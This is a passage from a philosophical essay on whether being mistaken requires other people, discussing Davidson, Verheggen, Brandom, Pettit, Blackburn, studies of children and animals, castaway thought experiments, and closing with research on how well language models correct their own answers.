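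7. So only a creature that has communicated with another can have beliefs, and only such a creature can believe something mistakenly.

Davidson supported the opening claim with an example about surprise. Someone believes there is a coin in their pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. A creature without beliefs might be startled, but to be surprised, this person must notice that what they believed differs from what they now see, which is a belief about a belief. In *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991), Davidson allowed that observers can call it a mistake, by their own standard, when a sunflower turns towards an artificial light. But he ascribed no beliefs to the sunflower, because it cannot think that it has made a mistake.

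*The Second Person* (1992) presents the problem about causes. When a dog salivates at the ringing of a bell, Davidson asked why we say it is responding to the bell rather than to the vibrating air near its ears or the stimulation of its nerves. The nerves seem the better answer, since stimulating them in the right way would produce the response without any bell. Davidson's answer was that people say "the bell" because they group ringings together. Similarly, when a child says "table" in front of tables, one line runs from the child to the table, another from the observer to the table, and a third between the child and the observer. The stimulus is where the first two lines meet. Davidson thought that without a second creature there would be no fact about what the child is responding to, and he stressed that he was not asking how anyone could find out.

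In *Externalisms* (2001), Davidson used an example of two creatures to explain how error arises. One says "Cow" when it sees cows, the other says "Vache", and each learns to expect a cow when it hears the other. One day somebody puts a fake cow among the real ones, and only one of the creatures responds to it. An observer can say that this creature has gone wrong, but could equally say that the two have different dispositions. For the case to involve more than different dispositions, the creatures themselves must be able to notice how it differs from the usual ones.

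Two lionesses hunting a gazelle are a partial example of this, because each watches the other as well as the prey. Davidson considered such a triangle necessary for thought but not sufficient, since animals can form one without making judgments. He thought language was also needed.

The least secure part of Davidson's argument is the claim that people can get the contrast between belief and truth only by communicating. In *Rational Animals*, he said he would have to show this to complete the argument, but added, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He said only that he had no idea how else anyone could arrive at the contrast. Instead of a proof, he offered an analogy with someone bolted to the ground, who can tell the direction of a distant object but not its distance. His later papers rely more on the claim that a solitary creature's responses are not about anything in particular.

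A second observer rules out causes inside either person's body as what a thought is about, but many other shared causes remain. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, asks what two people on a couch are thinking about when they watch television together. Their responses share many causes, including the light in front of the screen, the screen itself, the signal in the cable box and ultimately the Big Bang. Davidson once suggested picking the nearest shared cause, but then they would be thinking about the light.

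### A standard without a shared custom

Davidson thought that Kripke was right to bring in other people but wrong about what they contribute. All the sunflowers in a field turn together towards the sun, but they are not following a rule, and one that turned the other way would merely have a different disposition. Davidson also asked why a speaker ought to go on as others do. A society can punish people who go their own way, but fear of punishment only teaches them that others dislike what they did.

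Davidson also denied that speakers must share a language. If one of the last two speakers in the world spoke Sherpa and the other spoke English, they could still understand each other, and the same would be true if their vocal cords were so different that neither could make the other's sounds. Davidson's mother kept a record of how he talked at the age of three. Nobody else in the family spoke that way, but she understood him and he understood her.

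In *The Second Person*, Davidson argued that speakers use a word wrongly when they intend their listeners to understand them in a certain way but speak in a way that prevents this. Most people are easiest to understand when they talk as their listeners do, so they usually intend to do that too, and breaking with local usage is therefore often a mistake. But on Davidson's account, the mistake is the failure to carry out the intention, so a speaker who doesn't intend to follow local usage does not err by ignoring it.

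This is harder to apply to the learner who writes 28 for 19 + 19. The learner presumably intends the teacher to take the answer as the sum, which would make it wrong. But a sceptic will ask what makes this an intention about addition and not about f, the function that drops the carry. Davidson thought Kripke's puzzle had a fairly simple solution. The longer we interpret someone successfully, the better our grounds for expecting them to go on in the same way, and he saw no further question about which language they are speaking. But being able to predict the forgetful learner's next answer does not settle whether it will be a mistake.

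Davidson might reply that sums are a special case. He thought that adding involves an explicit procedure, which we can naturally call a rule, and that ordinary speech does not. He also complained that Kripke's mathematical examples leave out the object that both people can perceive. Giving the learner and the teacher two piles of nineteen counters would supply one. When they push the piles together and count, they get 38, and the learner's written answer conflicts with something they can both see. But the learner could have counted the pile without a teacher, so it is unclear why it would need anyone else to find out that it was wrong.

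### Verheggen's reconstruction

Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, offers the most developed answer. She separates two problems in Davidson's talk of causes. The distance problem is whether a creature is responding to the table or to something nearer, such as the stimulation of its nerves. Verheggen does not regard this as a real problem, because we can properly describe even a solitary animal as responding to things around it. The aspect problem is whether the word "table" is about the table, its colour, its shape, its surface or furniture in general. Even perfectly regular responses fit many such aspects, and adding more people who respond in the same way does not settle which one is meant. The speakers themselves have to treat some causes as the same and others as different, in a way that could be wrong. They therefore need the concept of error before their words can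 have definite meanings.

According to Verheggen, a person who had always been alone could not draw an objective line between right and wrong. Her example, from a book with Robert Myers that Ludwig quotes, is someone who regularly picks blackberries from a certain bush and one day finds no berries. She could conclude either that the bush is now empty or that she took a wrong turn and this is another bush. Either conclusion will be correct by her own standard, so she has not drawn an objective line, even though she seems to have discovered a false belief. If two people find the bare bush and disagree about whether it is the usual one, neither can settle the matter alone.

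Kusch's runner with a hangover was in a similar position, but Verheggen does not share Kusch's view that the content of a rule is not settled until somebody applies it. She considers the objection that two people who settle a dispute are only deciding together what to count as right. She replies that they do decide together what their words apply to, but after that, whether a word applies in a given case no longer depends on them. Once they have agreed on what counts as the same bush, they can both be wrong about whether the bush in front of them is the same one.

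Verheggen does not require speakers to have discussed every word in this way, since they can explain many words using other words. They only need a history that leads back, directly or indirectly, to conversations with someone about things both could perceive. So someone shipwrecked as an adult can still make mistakes. Her view resembles the past-tense version of the community thesis, except that the castaway need never have shared a rule with anyone.

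The account is circular, as Verheggen accepts. Two people can work out together what their words are about only if they already use words meaningfully, so the account can't explain how meaning arises from something simpler. As a non-reductionist, Verheggen does not think meaning can be explained in terms that leave meaning out. She claims only to have found a necessary condition for it. On her view, people acquire the concept of error and meaningful speech together, and they need another person to acquire either.

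Ludwig argues that the circularity makes it hard to see what the second person contributes. To disagree about the bush, two people must already have thoughts and a concept of error. If we grant them these from the start, we should grant them to the solitary person too. She can then find that new evidence contradicts what she believed, or recheck a calculation after relying on it has caused her trouble. Ludwig also doubts that whatever she decides will seem right to her, because the consequences of acting on a wrong decision will often show her that it was wrong.

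Suppose instead that neither the pair nor the solitary person has thoughts to begin with. Ludwig tests this with Robin, an exact physical duplicate of an ordinary adult, who forms by chance out of sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island. Robin appears to look for food, to be disappointed by an empty blackberry bush and to spell out "HELP" on the beach with stones. The obvious way to interpret her is as we would the original person. Verheggen has to say that the facts about Robin do not support this interpretation over some radically different one.

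Ludwig then adds Friday, a duplicate of the original person's best friend, who forms on the other side of the island. If a radically different interpretation fits Robin, a matching one should fit Friday. When the two meet and start arguing about bushes, the matching interpretations should still fit together. So if the facts about one of them don't settle which interpretation is right, the facts about both don't settle it either.

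Verheggen could refuse to look for the missing ingredient in a description that leaves out meaning, since she thinks that no such description could contain it. But Ludwig asks only that a difference in what people mean should rest on some difference in their behaviour and surroundings, which Davidson himself believed and which does not require a reduction. A non-reductionist can consistently say that the pair have thoughts and Robin does not, but it is hard to see what would justify drawing the line there. Ludwig suggests the weaker position that a thinker must be *able* to communicate with others, whether or not it has ever done so. This would keep most of what Davidson wanted while allowing that someone who had always been alone could be wrong.

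### Brandom's scorekeeping

Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), describes conversation as a practice in which speakers keep score on one another. Someone who makes a claim is committed to it and to what follows from it. Other speakers keep track of these commitments and of whether the person is entitled to the claim, for instance because they have given a good reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that what someone means by an utterance is fully captured by what it commits them to and what would entitle them to it.

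Suppose the forgetful learner says that 19 + 19 is 28. The teacher records the learner as committed to 28, and therefore to the claim that taking 19 from 28 leaves 19. If the learner has usually been reliable with small sums, the teacher may also count it as entitled to the answer until somebody objects. But the teacher is committed to 38. The error is the difference between the commitment the teacher attributes to the learner and the one the teacher accepts. The learner keeps score too, so from its perspective the teacher is wrong. They have no neutral record to consult, although each can give the other reasons to change the score.

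Brandom holds that error is not a matter of opinion, because every scorekeeper distinguishes between what somebody takes to be correct and what is correct. Scorekeepers disagree about which of the things people take to be correct really are, but none of them decides this by asking what most people think. Brandom therefore prefers to explain norms through relations between an "I" and a "thou" rather than between an "I" and a "we", where the community's verdict would be final. He still assumes that the speakers share a practice of giving and asking for reasons.

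The main objection is that a score of this kind does not determine what anyone means. Brandom wants to explain meaning through norms, so at the most basic level he has to describe utterances as sounds and marks that are proper or improper to produce in certain circumstances. Daniel Whiting has called them "normatively constrained noise- or mark-makings". Critics argue that many interpretations fit any such pattern of proper and improper use. The teacher's scoring of every sum so far is consistent with both plus and quus. Brandom can say that the norms also cover sums nobody has scored yet, but then he has to explain what fixes those norms. Scorekeeping describes well how one person's error appears to another, but it explains less well what makes the other person's standard the one that applies.

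### Pettit's genealogy of rule-following

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit imagines "humanoids", creatures like human beings who cannot yet follow rules, and asks which of their ordinary practices would lead them to do so. To follow a rule, in his sense, they must consciously and intentionally try to keep to it, aware that they may fail. He is most interested in rules that nobody can spell out, such as those people follow in judging that something is a game or a tool.

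At first, the humanoids can only respond to patterns, like a trained pigeon that pecks at triangular doors of any colour but attends to individual doors and not to triangularity. But to hunt a certain kind of animal with others, they must be able to think about the kind itself, and they will find it useful to have a word for it, such as "tigroo". Pettit's account of the capacity for joint action draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who reports that children between one and three hold their partners to a shared goal and protest when a partner does not play their part.

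Joint action does not yet give the humanoids a way to be wrong. If one of them calls an animal a tigroo and another disagrees, they may give up on the hunt. Each uses the word when it is disposed to, and nothing distinguishes an animal that prompts it to use the word from one that really is a tigroo.

Teaching changes how two people respond to disagreement, because a master and an apprentice assume that there is one pattern to recognise and that each of them can generally recognise it. If they disagree about an animal, they cannot both be right, so something must be interfering with at least one of them. Perhaps one is standing too far away or has poor eyesight. If the cause is not obvious, they can ask what others see, because one person is more likely to be colour-blind than to be the only one who sees the colour properly. Pettit insists that they defer to the majority to identify the animal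 correctly, not merely to avoid a quarrel. With experience, they learn to recognise common sources of interference and no longer need to check what the majority sees.

The forgetful learner fits this account well. When it answers 28 and the teacher answers 38, both assume that they are trying to find the same number, so they look for something that has gone wrong on one side. The missing carry is a good explanation. The learner doesn't have to accept the teacher's answer on trust, and the teacher might be the one who made the mistake.

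Alexander Miller suggested in 2018 that an earlier version of Pettit's account might be circular, because it presupposed the rule-following it was meant to explain. The master and the apprentice treat their disagreement as a sign of failure because they assume that they are tracking the same thing. If that assumption means holding themselves to a common rule, they are already following rules before the account has explained how they can.

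Pettit presents his new version as a possible response. He says the humanoids need not have these assumptions in mind. They make the assumptions only in the sense that they are disposed to act as if the assumptions were true, and they could not go on teaching one another if they rejected them. When they disagree, they stop, look for an obstruction and adjust. On this account, rule-following results from such habits, and the humanoids do not need to reason their way to it.

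This answers part of the worry. Pettit also cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that an early form of teaching began with adults leaving tools, half-finished tools and raw materials for the young to play with. Adults could do that without any idea of a correct performance. But Pettit's explanation of error relies on the later form, in which teacher and learner work together and treat their differences as failures. If treating a difference as a failure is only a habit of stopping and checking, the account is not circular. A critic can then ask whether the humanoids have the concept of error or merely behave like creatures that do. If it is more than a habit, the worry about circularity returns. Pettit would probably say that having the concept consists in having habits like these and being able to talk about them, which is plausible but contestable.

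Even if the genealogy succeeds, it does not show that error requires a second person. Pettit allows that an individual might notice over time that its responses vary, work out what sometimes obstructs them and try to track what it would recognise without the obstruction. He thinks this is conceivable but unlikely. He therefore disagrees with Davidson and Verheggen about what is possible, although all three give other people a central role in how humans come to think about error.

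### Children who correct a puppet

Children begin to enforce rules very early. *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, reports two studies of two- and three-year-olds. An adult taught each child a simple new game, then a puppet asked to join in and made a mistake in the game. In the control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it was not a mistake. Both age groups protested, criticised or tried to teach the puppet more often when it had made a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly.

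The children treated the same action as wrong in one context and acceptable in another, which Davidson's sunflowers could not do. The puppet's movements were the same in both conditions, so an odd movement alone cannot explain the children's reactions.

Later experiments varied the cues the children were given. Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello reported in 2011 that three-year-olds treated a new action as having a right way to do it if an adult simply performed it as though it were familiar, without teaching it or using words like "should". In a 2016 study by Schmidt and other colleagues, three-year-olds inferred a rule from a single action, even though the adult had done nothing to suggest one, and they objected when somebody else broke it. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022) taught a sorting game to 376 children aged five to eight from eight societies. In all eight, the children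 intervened more often when another child seemed to be breaking the rules than when the other child was following them, though how often they intervened and in what style varied.

These results give Pettit some support, because they show young children treating a difference between two people as a fault in one of them. They also suggest that children need little teaching to do this. The three-year-olds in the 2016 study came up with a rule that no adult had given them, which makes it less likely that children simply adopt the idea of correctness from their teachers.

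These experiments don't test the claim that a solitary creature could not have the concept of error. All the children had grown up among people, and most could already talk. The experiments also concern other people's mistakes in games with arbitrary rules, where a social origin is easiest to believe. Davidson was interested in the thought that one's own belief might be false.

The evidence on false belief is a problem for Davidson. In an experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983), children heard a story about a boy who puts some chocolate away and does not see his mother move it. When asked where the boy would look for it, none of the three-year-olds pointed to the place where he had left it, while most of the children over six did. If three-year-olds have no concept of a false belief, Davidson would have to conclude that they have no beliefs, even though they argue with puppets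 about the rules of games. He could reply that the test is too demanding and that younger children have the concept but cannot apply it to the story. But if the concept is easier to have than the test suggests, it is harder to deny that animals have it too.

### Animals that decline or reconsider

Animals can respond to their own uncertainty. J. David Smith and colleagues (1995) trained a bottlenose dolphin to press one paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another when it heard a lower tone. A third response let it skip the trial. The dolphin skipped mostly when the tone was so slightly below 2,100 hertz that it could hardly tell the difference, and human listeners behaved much the same way on the same task. The dolphin may have known when it was unsure, or it may have learned to treat tones just below 2,100 hertz as a third category with its own response.

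Robert Hampton's *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001) makes the second kind of explanation less likely. Hampton showed each of two monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let it choose whether to take a memory test. A correct answer earned a favourite food and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining the test guaranteed a less attractive food. The monkeys chose before they saw the test pictures, so they could not base their choice on how difficult the pictures looked. On some trials, they had to take the test. Both monkeys were more accurate on the tests they had chosen than on the ones they had to take, and both declined far more often when Hampton had not shown them a picture before the delay.

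The monkeys seem to have been using some signal of how well they remembered. Such a signal is useful for avoiding mistakes, but using it does not show that they had the idea of a mistake. A car's fuel gauge helps its driver avoid running out of petrol, even though the car has no idea of running out. A monkey also declines a test before giving any answer, so it has no past answer to find fault with.

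Experiments in which animals change their minds come closer. Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues (2022) let great apes form a view about which of two rewards was larger and then showed them evidence against it. The apes stopped and rechecked before choosing. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds did not. In a second study, the participants formed a view about where a reward was, and then a partner chose the other place. Children of both ages rechecked, but the apes ignored the disagreement.

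This is the most relevant result for the claim that error is social in origin, and it partly supports the claim and partly counts against it. The youngest children reconsidered in response to another person's disagreement before they did so in response to conflicting physical evidence, as Davidson and Pettit might have predicted. The apes reconsidered because of the physical evidence alone. They had lived with other apes and with human keepers, so they were not socially isolated, but they had no language in which to settle a dispute. In a 2025 study by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues, *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs*, chimpanzees kept to their first choice of box when the evidence for another box was weaker and switched when it was stronger. They also took account of signs that earlier evidence had been misleading.

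Davidson had already considered a similar case, from the philosopher Donald Weiss. Weiss imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who grows up alone and has no language. Arthur fails to hammer a piece of metal into shape, paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up and builds a hotter fire. Weiss thought anyone watching would conclude that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objected that, in describing Arthur, Weiss had assumed what he was trying to prove, but he agreed that if Arthur was surprised, Arthur had reflective thoughts. Davidson's own view implies that Arthur could not be surprised, since Arthur has never communicated with anyone.

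One way to resolve the conflict is to require less of a believer. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies opposes Davidson's claim that only human beings can think, and argues that his account of triangulation does not need the rich concept of belief he built into it. Roskies points out that in Davidson's "The Second Person", interaction with another creature settles what a thought is about, and a much thinner concept of belief is enough for that. An ape that goes back to check the evidence might have this thinner concept. Davidson could still insist that rechecking is only a clever way of responding to conflicting cues. But he would then have to explain why the same behaviour in a five-year-old is evidence of something more, and he could not simply answer that the child can talk.

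## The view that a learner can be wrong by its own standard

An ape can go back to check its evidence without anyone correcting it. Individualists think a more developed version of this ability is enough for an agent to be wrong, because the agent can supply the standard that its own performance fails to meet. They need some fact about the agent that would make 28 the wrong answer to 19 + 19, and many have looked for that fact in what the agent is disposed to do.

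### Meaning as a disposition

The simplest proposal is that people mean addition by "+" if they are disposed to answer any question of the form "x + y = ?" with the sum. The proposal is attractive because dispositions cover more cases than past behaviour does. Someone who has never added 68 and 57 may still be disposed to answer 125, which suggests that they mean plus and not quus. Kripke thought the proposal failed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides his objections into problems of finitude, error and normativity.

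The finitude problem is that a sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for numbers too long for anyone to take in, so that a person's dispositions fit both functions. The forgetful learner illustrates the error problem. It is disposed to answer 28, so the proposal implies that it uses "+" to mean f, the function that drops the carry, and that its answer is correct. The same reasoning would make any systematic mistake the correct use of a sign with an unusual meaning.

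Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, explains the normativity problem, the gap between what people will say and what they should say, in terms of guidance. A disposition cannot guide speakers or make their answers reasonable from their own point of view. Reiland finds this convincing for words, which people use intentionally, but points out that most dispositionalists now want to explain what mental representations are about. A mind can represent something as a table without intentionally following a rule, so guidance is not needed there, though the problems of finitude and error remain.

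Blackburn replied to the finitude problem by comparing people with glass. A glass is brittle even though there are infinitely many places where it could break. It would break if it struck a rock on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, someone who cannot do a huge sum may be disposed to use procedures that would produce the answer if repeated often enough. A sceptic might suspect that the procedures would change partway through a very long calculation. Blackburn compared this to suspecting that the glass is "shmittle" rather than brittle, meaning that it breaks when struck except in certain cases nobody has observed, which is only the old doubt about induction.

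In 2015 Boghossian objected that the comparison between the glass and a person fails, because the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, while a person might need a brain the size of the universe to take in the largest numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain that size, though this does not give the actual Jones the potential to be world champion. The objection seems right, but it doesn't favor communities over individuals, since Blackburn pointed out that communities' dispositions are finite too. It also matters little for 19 + 19, which the learner can work out in several ways.

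### The answer a learner would keep

Blackburn addressed the error problem by pointing out that people withdraw answers as well as give them. He proposed that what someone means depends on their "extended dispositions". On this view, the function they mean by "+" is the one whose values are the answers they are disposed to give and to retain after investigation. For sums they cannot work out, the value is the answer they would accept if they repeated their usual procedures enough times.

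Suppose a learner writes 28 for 19 + 19, then counts two piles of nineteen counters, gets 38 and corrects its answer. It would do the same for 15 + 17 and every other sum with a carry. Its written method yields f, but the answers it keeps are sums. By Blackburn's condition it means addition, so 28 was an error by the learner's own standard. No other person is needed. The learner doesn't even have to count, because its disposition depends on what it would do if it counted.

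Now suppose that another learner also counts 38 counters but keeps 28 as its written answer to 19 + 19. It agrees that the piles contain 38 counters but sees no conflict, and it never withdraws the answer, however long it investigates. Blackburn's condition implies that this learner means f and that 28 is correct. This makes some sense, because the learner does not use "+" to work out how many things there will be when two piles are put together, which is a large part of what addition is for. Blackburn thought that people who really followed a bent rule would usually differ from other people in other ways too. For example, a bricklayer who takes "add two bricks at a time" to mean two up to a thousand and four after that may object to the order straight away, because he cannot carry four.

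A teacher would mark both learners wrong. But for the learner who never withdraws 28, Blackburn's condition supports only the criticism that it is not doing the exercise assigned to the class. Anyone who thinks it is adding badly needs a different standard to support that claim.

The condition also depends heavily on what counts as investigation. If the learner checks by redoing the columns, it will keep 28. If it counts, it will switch to 38, and a domineering classmate might get it to write 41. Blackburn cannot say that only good investigations count, since that would assume a standard for investigating. A better answer is that the learner ranks its own methods. It lets counting overrule the columns but never the reverse, and an observer could discover this fact about it. A sceptic can still describe the crossing-out as a change of rule. Andrea Guardo has raised a general form of this worry,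 which Reiland reports as the "Privilege problem". Even if we can pick out a set of dispositions that excludes the apparent mistakes, why should that set determine what someone means, rather than the wider set that includes them?

Blackburn would concede some of this, since he agreed with Kripke that dispositions do not explain what it is to be faithful to a rule. He claimed only that they give us standards for judging which function someone means. He thought the judgment itself might express an attitude, much as Hume thought moral judgments do. Henry Jackman defends the more ambitious view that a speaker's dispositions fix the meanings of all their words together, not one at a time. This view suits the two learners well, because how they count and share things out would help fix what they mean by "+".

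### Normal conditions

In 2020 Jared Warren proposed a way to exclude mistakes without mentioning investigation. On his account, Jones means addition if, in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, he is stably disposed to answer with the sum. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside Jones interferes with his thinking, as drunkenness, exhaustion or breathing mind-altering chemicals would. Reiland counts a disposition as stable only if checking and rechecking produce the same response, which is close to Blackburn's idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead takes stability to mean that, as Jones answers more questions, the ratio of answers that are not the sum to answers that are tends towards zero.

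Either way, the proposal handles ordinary slips well. If Jones says 124 when he is tired and 125 when he is rested, only the second answer counts towards what he means. But the forgetful learner gets 28 every time it redoes the columns, even if it is sober and rested. Warren could say that the missing carry itself interferes with the learner's thinking, but if the learner is computing f, nothing is interfering. Only someone who already takes the learner to be adding can treat the missing carry as a fault, so the word "normal" would presuppose the meaning that the theory was supposed to explain.

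Miller and Olivia Sultanescu make this objection in a more general form. Jones might mean any of infinitely many functions other than addition, and if he did, his sums would sometimes be wrong. The description of normal situations has to exclude all of these possibilities, and it is hard to see how it could without saying that Jones means addition. Warren reasonably replies that the objection works only if Jones could have the right disposition and still mean something else, which is impossible if meaning addition just is having that disposition. The forgetful learner is a harder case for Warren because the mistake is part of the learner's stable behaviour, and many people who accept everything he says about normal situations would still want to call it a mistake.

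David Lewis suggested interpreting people as meaning the most natural function that is consistent with their use. Quaddition is less natural than addition because it treats small and large numbers differently. But f has a short formula and treats every column alike, and unlike addition it matches the learner's answers. James Shaw recently proposed that people mean the most regular continuation of their "clearly good applications". This would favour addition if 28 were not among those applications, but whether it is one of them is the question at issue.

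### Earlier and later selves

Blackburn also gave an argument that does not depend on dispositions. He wrote that the members of a community stand to each other as "the momentary time-slices of ...". Kripke's sceptic, who asks what makes a person today faithful to the rule they adopted yesterday, could just as well ask what makes one person follow the same rule as another.

Blackburn distinguished a whole practice from its exposed part, the limited number of cases people have dealt with so far. He imagined a "thoroughly Goodmanned" community (after the philosopher Nelson Goodman), whose members agree on every sum they have done but have each understood the examples differently. Nothing in the exposed practice shows that our own community is not like this. If we must produce a fact that rules it out, we can't do so any better than a person alone. If we may instead simply regard one another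 as sharing a rule, as Kripke's sceptical solution allows, then a solitary person can likewise regard their past self as having understood "+" as they do now.

Michael Esfeld argued in 2001, much as Kusch had, that a past self cannot reply. Two people who go on differently from the same examples can negotiate until they agree, but a solitary person's present self always has a privileged position. Esfeld made the same objection to Paul Gerrans's suggestion that people can form a community within themselves by imagining how they would act in various circumstances. He argued that an imagined self cannot give the kind of feedback another person can.

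Esfeld is right about the difference, and it is a problem for Blackburn's claim that the cases are parallel. But people who answer back may be mistaken, so being contradicted is not the same as being wrong. The test for error is whether anything can count against the present self's opinion, and a past self can leave behind things that do. Suppose a castaway drills two rows of nineteen holes, adds 19 and 19 in her head and cuts 28 pegs. The next day she has ten empty holes, which count against her answer even if she decides that 28 was correct.

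Blackburn made a similar point about Wittgenstein's diarist, whose entries seem impossible to correct partly because nothing depends on them. If the diarist used them to predict sensations, or to bring about more pleasant ones, some of the predictions would fail. Blackburn concluded that "System soon enforces recognition of fallibility." A defender of Esfeld could correctly reply that the empty holes show only that a plan has failed, and that the castaway still has to decide whether to blame her arithmetic, her counting or her drilling. But two castaways would face the same decision, and they could not identify the mistake just by disagreeing with each other.

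### Castaways who correct themselves

Individualists have also tried to describe people who have been alone from birth and are obviously following rules. *Normativity and Community* sets out three such cases, with replies.

Baker and Hacker imagine a castaway who decorates the walls of his house by copying a pattern in which a dash alternates with three dots. When he notices four dots in a row, he looks annoyed, rubs one out and compares the marks nearby with his master copy. Baker and Hacker think this behaviour makes his rule visible. Williams doubts this. She suggests that perhaps the pattern called for four dots at that point and the castaway was rebelling against it, or perhaps he had given up one game and started another. She thinks his behaviour looks like correction only because of how we would understand the master pattern.

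But Williams's stories predict different behaviour. If the castaway were rebelling against the master copy, he would have no reason to keep consulting it. If he had started a new game, the new pattern should show up on later walls. If he rubs out the fourth dot wherever he finds it and goes back to the master copy whenever he hesitates, these simpler alternatives become hard to believe. Some contrived rule will always fit what he does, but the same is true of a pupil in a classroom. The shared practice of a classroom may explain how people there recognise a correction, but it does not rule out that the castaway is making one.

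Several writers attribute the second example to the philosopher Michael Dummett. A Rubik's cube washes up on the island of someone who has always lived alone, and he learns to solve it on demand, but only with the help of some rough diagrams. Blackburn thought that such a person would have a technique whatever anyone else believed about him, just as an island considered in isolation can have a tree on it. Norman Lillegard found the story unintelligible. He asked where the castaway would get the idea that the cube has a solution. The castaway might find one arrangement more pleasing than another, Lillegard argued, but there would be nothing correct about reaching it. Kusch compares the castaway to ants, which leave scent marks that lead them back to food but presumably have no idea of correctness.

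Lillegard seems right that six plain faces do not become the castaway's standard merely because we would call the cube solved. His diagrams are a more promising candidate. If one of them led him to the wrong arrangement and he went through the moves, found the bad step and redrew it, he would be treating the diagram as faulty. Nothing in Kusch's example suggests that ants do this. But Dummett's story mentions no such repair, so as it stands it is the least convincing of the three.

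The third castaway, invented by Grant Gillett, marks his pots of dried fruit with a berry juice that turns red when heated. A change in his brain then stops him from seeing red properly. He looks for a red pot, finds none and behaves as if the fruit has run out, although there is plenty left. Later he bleeds an animal, and the odd colour of the blood lets him discover what has gone wrong. Gillett concludes that the castaway, on his own, can find the difference between seeming right and being right.

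Kusch objects that being disappointed about fruit is not the same as understanding correctness, and that anyone who could reason from the colour of blood to a fault in their own eyesight must already have the concept. Both points are sound, and they show that the castaway does not acquire the concept from this experience. But an individualist can accept that the castaway already had it, so Kusch needs a separate argument that it could only have come from other people. The pots are a better example than the cube because the fruit is still there whatever the castaway thinks, remembers or decides.

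### The first follower of a rule

McGinn argued that people do invent rules and that the inventor of a rule is the first to follow it, which would be impossible if following a rule always required other people who followed it too. Kusch replied that inventing a rule is different from following it. Somebody presumably invented the rules of rugby, but nobody could follow them alone, because following them means playing with others.

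This reply shows that McGinn's argument does not work for every rule. To defend the thesis that a rule-follower needs others who follow the same rule, Kusch would have to show that all rules are like those of rugby in this respect, and many do not seem to be. Whoever invented the first card game for one player could apparently have dealt the cards, played, and even cheated before telling anyone about the game. The argument weakens the past-tense thesis much less, since that inventor would have learned many other rules from other people.

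McGinn also asked us to imagine that everyone else dies while you are asleep. It seems absurd that you would wake up unable to follow rules. Kusch thinks this merely restates the individualist's position. That may be so for someone who holds that only current members of a group can follow rules, but the example shows that such a person has to accept that you could get the same sums as the day before, by the same method, and none of them could be right or wrong. Again, the past-tense thesis avoids this difficulty.

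### A sense of how to go on

Hannah Ginsborg's view falls between dispositionalism and the claim that nothing more basic can explain meaning. A child who has seen "2, 4, 6" and writes "8" may feel that this is the appropriate way to continue, even without the idea of a rule such as "add two". Ginsborg thinks this sense of appropriateness is primitive, meaning that it does not depend on grasping a rule first. On her view, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give sums as answers and to take those answers as appropriate in light of earlier use. Taking the answers as appropriate distinguishes a person from an automaton that prints the same numerals. Ginsborg regards these norms as natural rather than created by a society, so her view does not require the child to have a teacher.

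Ginsborg's account helps more with normativity than with error. When the forgetful learner writes 28, the answer seems to it the right way to go on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ginsborg counts an application as correct if the person is disposed to regard it as appropriate, which would make 28 correct. She could say that the learner would regard 38 as appropriate once it had counted the counters, but then her explanation of the error would rely mostly on Blackburn's idea of investigation.

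Critics have also asked why a sceptic could not reinterpret the concept of correctness itself. The child might take its answer to be "quorrect", which means the same as "correct" until a certain date and something different afterwards. Ginsborg replies that correctness is a special case that nobody can reinterpret in this way, but Reiland thinks she needs to say more to make this plausible. Sultanescu objects that Ginsborg cannot say someone is mistaken when they see an artwork that looks like a table, say "table" and feel that this was appropriate. Reiland answers that this person has used the word correctly and is wrong about the object. He is more troubled by people who misuse words on purpose, and suggests that Ginsborg's view works best for activities like continuing a series, where deliberate misuse is not possible.

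### Language models that check their own answers

In 2025 and 2026 several groups looked for the behaviour Blackburn's condition describes in large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Typically, the researchers ask a model a question, show it its own answer and ask it to look again, without saying whether the answer was right. Most of the models they tested are much less capable than the best ones of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

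Reviewing its own answer helps a model most when the answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula was true. Such assignments are hard to find but easy to check. Review removed about 66% of the errors on average and turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of problems. On tests of reasoning and expert knowledge, it turned right answers into wrong ones on as many as 13.25% of problems.

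Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found similarly uneven results in 29 models. Reconsidering lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but it raised one small model's score on school mathematics problems from 17% to 43%. Even that model abandoned 44 of its 230 initially correct answers.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often check their work unprompted. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight of these models did after first reaching a possible answer to a mathematics problem. In over 90% of cases, further reflection left the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong. The share of cases in which it corrected a wrong answer was usually below 2%. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that checking corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed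 answers, all by changing their formatting. This recalls Wittgenstein's remark about someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

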